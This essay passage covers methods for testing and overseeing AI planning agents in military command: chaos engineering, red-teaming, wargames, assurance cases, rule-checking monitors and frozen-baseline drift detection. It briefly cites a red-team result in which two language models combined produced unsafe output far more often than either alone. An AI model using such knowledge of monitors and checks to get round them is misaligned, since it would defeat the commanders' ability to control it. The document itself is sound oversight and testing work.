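1. The team runs the software on 400 problems from past exercises. It records the enemy's location, the coalition's own positions, the number of units and whether each plan would have worked.
2. It then cuts the fuel reports from one airfield without telling the planners.
3. The software proposes flying forty aircraft from that airfield, which has run out of fuel. The records show that it treated yesterday's figure as current.
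4. Planners and engineers agree on what it should have done, which was to point out the old figure and offer a plan that did not depend on it.
5. Engineers retrain the software on this case and on harsher ones, such as three silent airfields or a forged fuel report.
6. Testers repeat the original 400 problems and add new ones that the engineers have not seen.
7. Until the software passes, staff draft plans themselves whenever a fuel report is more than six hours old.

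The last step changes the allocation, so it can protect the headquarters even if the retraining fails.

### Does deliberate stress make a system stronger?

There is good reason to doubt that any improvement would carry over to war, because the chaos team can use only shocks it can imagine. Its scenarios, like other synthetic data, reflect its beliefs about the enemy. Suppose that after retraining, the software's success rate rises from 40 to 90 per cent on the team's own scenarios, but only from 40 to 45 per cent on scenarios written by an allied country's officers. The software has then mostly learned the kinds of scenario the first team invents. Using a program to generate scenarios does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to decide what counts as plausible. Without such limits, the program may be rewarded for absurd scenarios, such as an enemy with 10,000 submarines.

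Retraining can also introduce new faults. In a made-up case, it cuts the failure rate in extreme situations from 60 to 20 per cent but raises it in ordinary ones from 2 to 3 per cent. The total number of failures falls only if more than 1 situation in 41 is extreme. But if a failure in an extreme situation does 100 times as much harm, retraining is worthwhile even when only 1 situation in 4,000 is extreme. The choice depends on how often extreme situations occur, which nobody knows.

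Salako and Muhammad describe methods for applying test evidence from an old version of a system to a new one, but some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement, which is in doubt here.

Much of the recent work on chaos engineering for AI involves civilian language-model agents. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025) described chaos engineering for teams of such agents as largely unexplored. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) has since applied it to agents that use tools, and *MA-Mesh* (2026) shuts agents down mid-task, alters their prompts, disturbs their inputs and outputs, or does all of these at once. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injects faults into the messages between agents and looks for failures that raise no alarm. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*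 (2026) adds tracing, so testers can follow the effects of a fault such as a delay between the planning agent and the coding agent.

A headquarters could use the same techniques to test whether its planning software detects when the agent that tracks fuel stops responding. But an experiment that breaks parts at random simulates accidents better than attacks, because an enemy will choose the worst part to break. Fixing one fault also does not show that the software will handle a different one.

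Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, is closer to facing a real enemy. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment on two language models that each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of harmful requests when attacked alone. An attacker who used both together got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. This result is a strong reason to red-team a whole command system as well as each of its parts, although the experiment did not test a command system.

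Wargames test how people use a machine. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game about a fight between American and Russian companies (units of roughly a hundred soldiers). Participants played once without AI and once with it. Remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that crewed and fully autonomous ones did not, and the other side easily exploited them. Players often used the robotic vehicles as bait. The discussions changed how players used the machines and identified limitations that engineers should fix before commanders would accept the machines.

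Two games cannot provide a failure rate. The researchers also wrote the rules for what the AI could do, so the result shows how players would use such vehicles if they worked as described. That still helps in deciding how to divide the work, because a designer who expected officers to supervise a vehicle carefully might learn that they prefer to sacrifice it.

There is decent evidence that deliberate stress finds faults, but not that it makes a command system better at handling unfamiliar ones. To test whether it does, engineers could train two copies of the same software for the same length of time, one on the chaos team's scenarios and one on ordinary data. Outside officers would then set problems for both.

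Somebody also has to act on the test results. Exercises before 2003 had already shown that the Patriot had trouble identifying friendly aircraft, so a chaos team that could only write reports might have made no difference.

### Why broad claims about agents fail

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues published the most thorough review of testing for agents in command and control. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They then examined what each practice assumes about the system under test and grouped the eight assumptions they found into four clusters.

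| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide its behaviour into classes, list its inputs and list the systems it connects to | It chooses its own sources and combines its tools in new ways |
| Stability | Repeated trials are comparable, evidence lasts until a declared change, and the objective stays fixed | Its memory grows, and it reorders its priorities |
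| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that no specification covers |
| Supervisability | An operator understands it and has the awareness, authority and time to step in | It produces proposals faster than staff can follow them |

One of their hypothetical cases shows how the first cluster fails. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

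Testing each agent separately would also miss conflicts between their plans. For example, separate agents might plan the supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for one operation. Each plan could be sound on its own, but the plans could assume different timetables and different positions for the same forces. Human staffs used to catch such conflicts when they talked to one another, and that check disappears when software does the coordinating.

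A broad claim, such as "this system is safe for operational planning", fails even if the test results are accurate, because nobody can show that behaviour in the tests represents behaviour in service. A narrow claim requires much less extrapolation from the tests. For example, testers can check the claim that "with these six data feeds and an empty memory, the agent never sends an order without the commander's signature".

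Richard and colleagues derive ten such claims. In plain words, developers should be able to show that:

- **For specifiability,** they trust the agent only for a stated role and context; testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine; and something checks the most consequential actions against rules before the agent carries them out.
- **For stability,** testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and get a correction to everything that relied on the wrong information while there is still time.
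- **For composability,** testers can measure how the whole differs from its parts, observe what passes between agents, trace a failure to its origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in combination.

Telling a real change from ordinary variation takes many test runs. Suppose an agent produced a workable plan in 90 of 100 runs last month and in 84 of 100 this month. That drop could easily be chance, but the same percentage drop with 1,000 runs each month almost certainly would not be. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

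The review makes no claims about supervisability, because they would require experiments on people, which it did not cover. It therefore offers the least help with human approval. Its findings also come from public documents, so classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Many of the proposed remedies are new, and nobody has validated them in a headquarters.

### Assurance cases and evidence that expires

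An assurance case sets out why people should trust a system for a particular use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For the planning software, it might look like this:

- **Claim:** In air campaigns with up to 300 aircraft and fuel reports less than six hours old, the software proposes an impossible plan in fewer than 1 case in 100.
- **Evidence:** It proposed none in 300 varied problems.
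- **Argument:** Officers from outside the project wrote the problems, some of which included jamming and false reports. The version, data feeds and memory in the tests match those in service.

The argument that links the evidence to the claim deserves the most scrutiny, because it can fail even when the evidence is sound. If the officers all attended the same staff college, or the memory in service now holds three months of old plans, the 300 problems no longer support the claim.

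The limits in the claim form the operating envelope. Makers of self-driving cars similarly state the weather, roads and speeds for which they designed the vehicle. Richard and colleagues warn that an envelope is harder to apply to command, because an enemy tries to change the conditions. A headquarters can measure how old a fuel report is, but not whether the enemy has begun a new kind of deception. The envelope therefore has to rely on signs that staff can observe, such as two sensors disagreeing more often than usual, but some dangerous conditions will produce no observable sign.

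A separate, simpler program can also check each action an agent attempts while the system runs, and block any that breaks a rule before it takes effect. It could stop any unsigned order, or any shot beyond the battery's cap on interceptors. Engineers can verify a short list of rules like these far more completely than they can verify a language model. The program cannot check whether a plan serves the commander's intent, because nobody can turn an intention like "keep the neighbours calm" into a precise rule.

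Evidence should also lapse after a set period, and sooner if somebody adds a data source, connects another agent or changes the model. To detect undeclared changes, engineers can keep a frozen copy of the system as the testers last saw it, and regularly give it some of the same inputs as the live one. If the two begin to disagree more than they usually do, the live system's memory has probably changed its behaviour. The copy has to be frozen because a baseline that kept adjusting could hide a slow decline.

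Retesting after every small change would be slow. The American medical-device regulator lets manufacturers get approval in advance for a limited range of changes, and Richard and colleagues suggest that armed forces could do the same. They leave open how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new test. If the threshold is too low, false alarms will repeatedly force the headquarters to stop using its software. A monitor that checks every hour and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks would give one about every four days.

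### When to widen or narrow a machine's control

These methods suggest rules for changing a machine's degree of control. The rules below are a proposal, and no armed force has published a trial of them.

| Result | Change in control | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The software meets its target failure rate, passes an outside team's scenarios and still passes every old test | Widen by one degree, for one stage of one function, inside the tested envelope | The senior officer who answers for the risk, after independent testers report |
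| It passes the chaos team's scenarios but not the outside team's | No change | The same officer |
| Somebody changes the model or connects a new system | Return to the last degree that the remaining evidence supports | Nobody: the change is automatic |
| Conditions leave the envelope | Narrow at once | The watch officer or the checking program |
| A failure nearly causes a catastrophe | Narrow at once and reopen the assurance case | Any officer on watch; only the senior officer can restore control |
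| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | Send them fewer cases, or require the evidence for software that acts alone | The head of the section, with the testers |

The software's control is deliberately easier to narrow than to widen. If a watch officer wrongly takes airlift scheduling away from the software, some deliveries will be late, but wrongly widening its control could crash an aircraft. The people who build the software should not decide whether to widen its control, because they have an interest in the answer. Independent testers can say what the evidence supports, but someone responsible for the mission has to weigh that evidence against the military need.

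A single failure does not disprove a low failure rate, since a system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials should fail about three times in 30,000. But one failure can reveal a cause that nobody had considered, and an enemy may be able to reproduce that cause at will. So a near-catastrophe should prompt a review of the division of work, even if the overall failure rate looks acceptable.

Missile defence needs a different rule for narrowing the software's role, because taking control away from it in the middle of a volley could lead to the loss of a city. The commander should choose the fallback beforehand. The battery might finish the current volley under its existing limits, then hand part of its sector to another battery while engineers investigate.

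Airlift shows how widening could work and its main weakness. For 60 days, the software could make schedules that staff compare with their own but do not use. If none of its 30,000 load assignments is dangerous, the senior officer might let it act on routine cargo unless vetoed. If a war then closes half the airfields and doubles the number of loads, conditions are outside the envelope, and under the rules the software goes back to recommending just as the staff become busiest. The commander may reasonably decide to let it keep acting, but should record that as a decision to accept an untested risk. Testing with closed airfields and doubled loads in peacetime would make that decision less risky.

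No test result would move the approval of a strike on another state beyond "inform". Trials could improve the software's estimates of damage and civilian casualties, because testers can compare those estimates with the results of real strikes. Trials cannot show how a foreign government would respond, and simulated crises would not count towards the 30,000.
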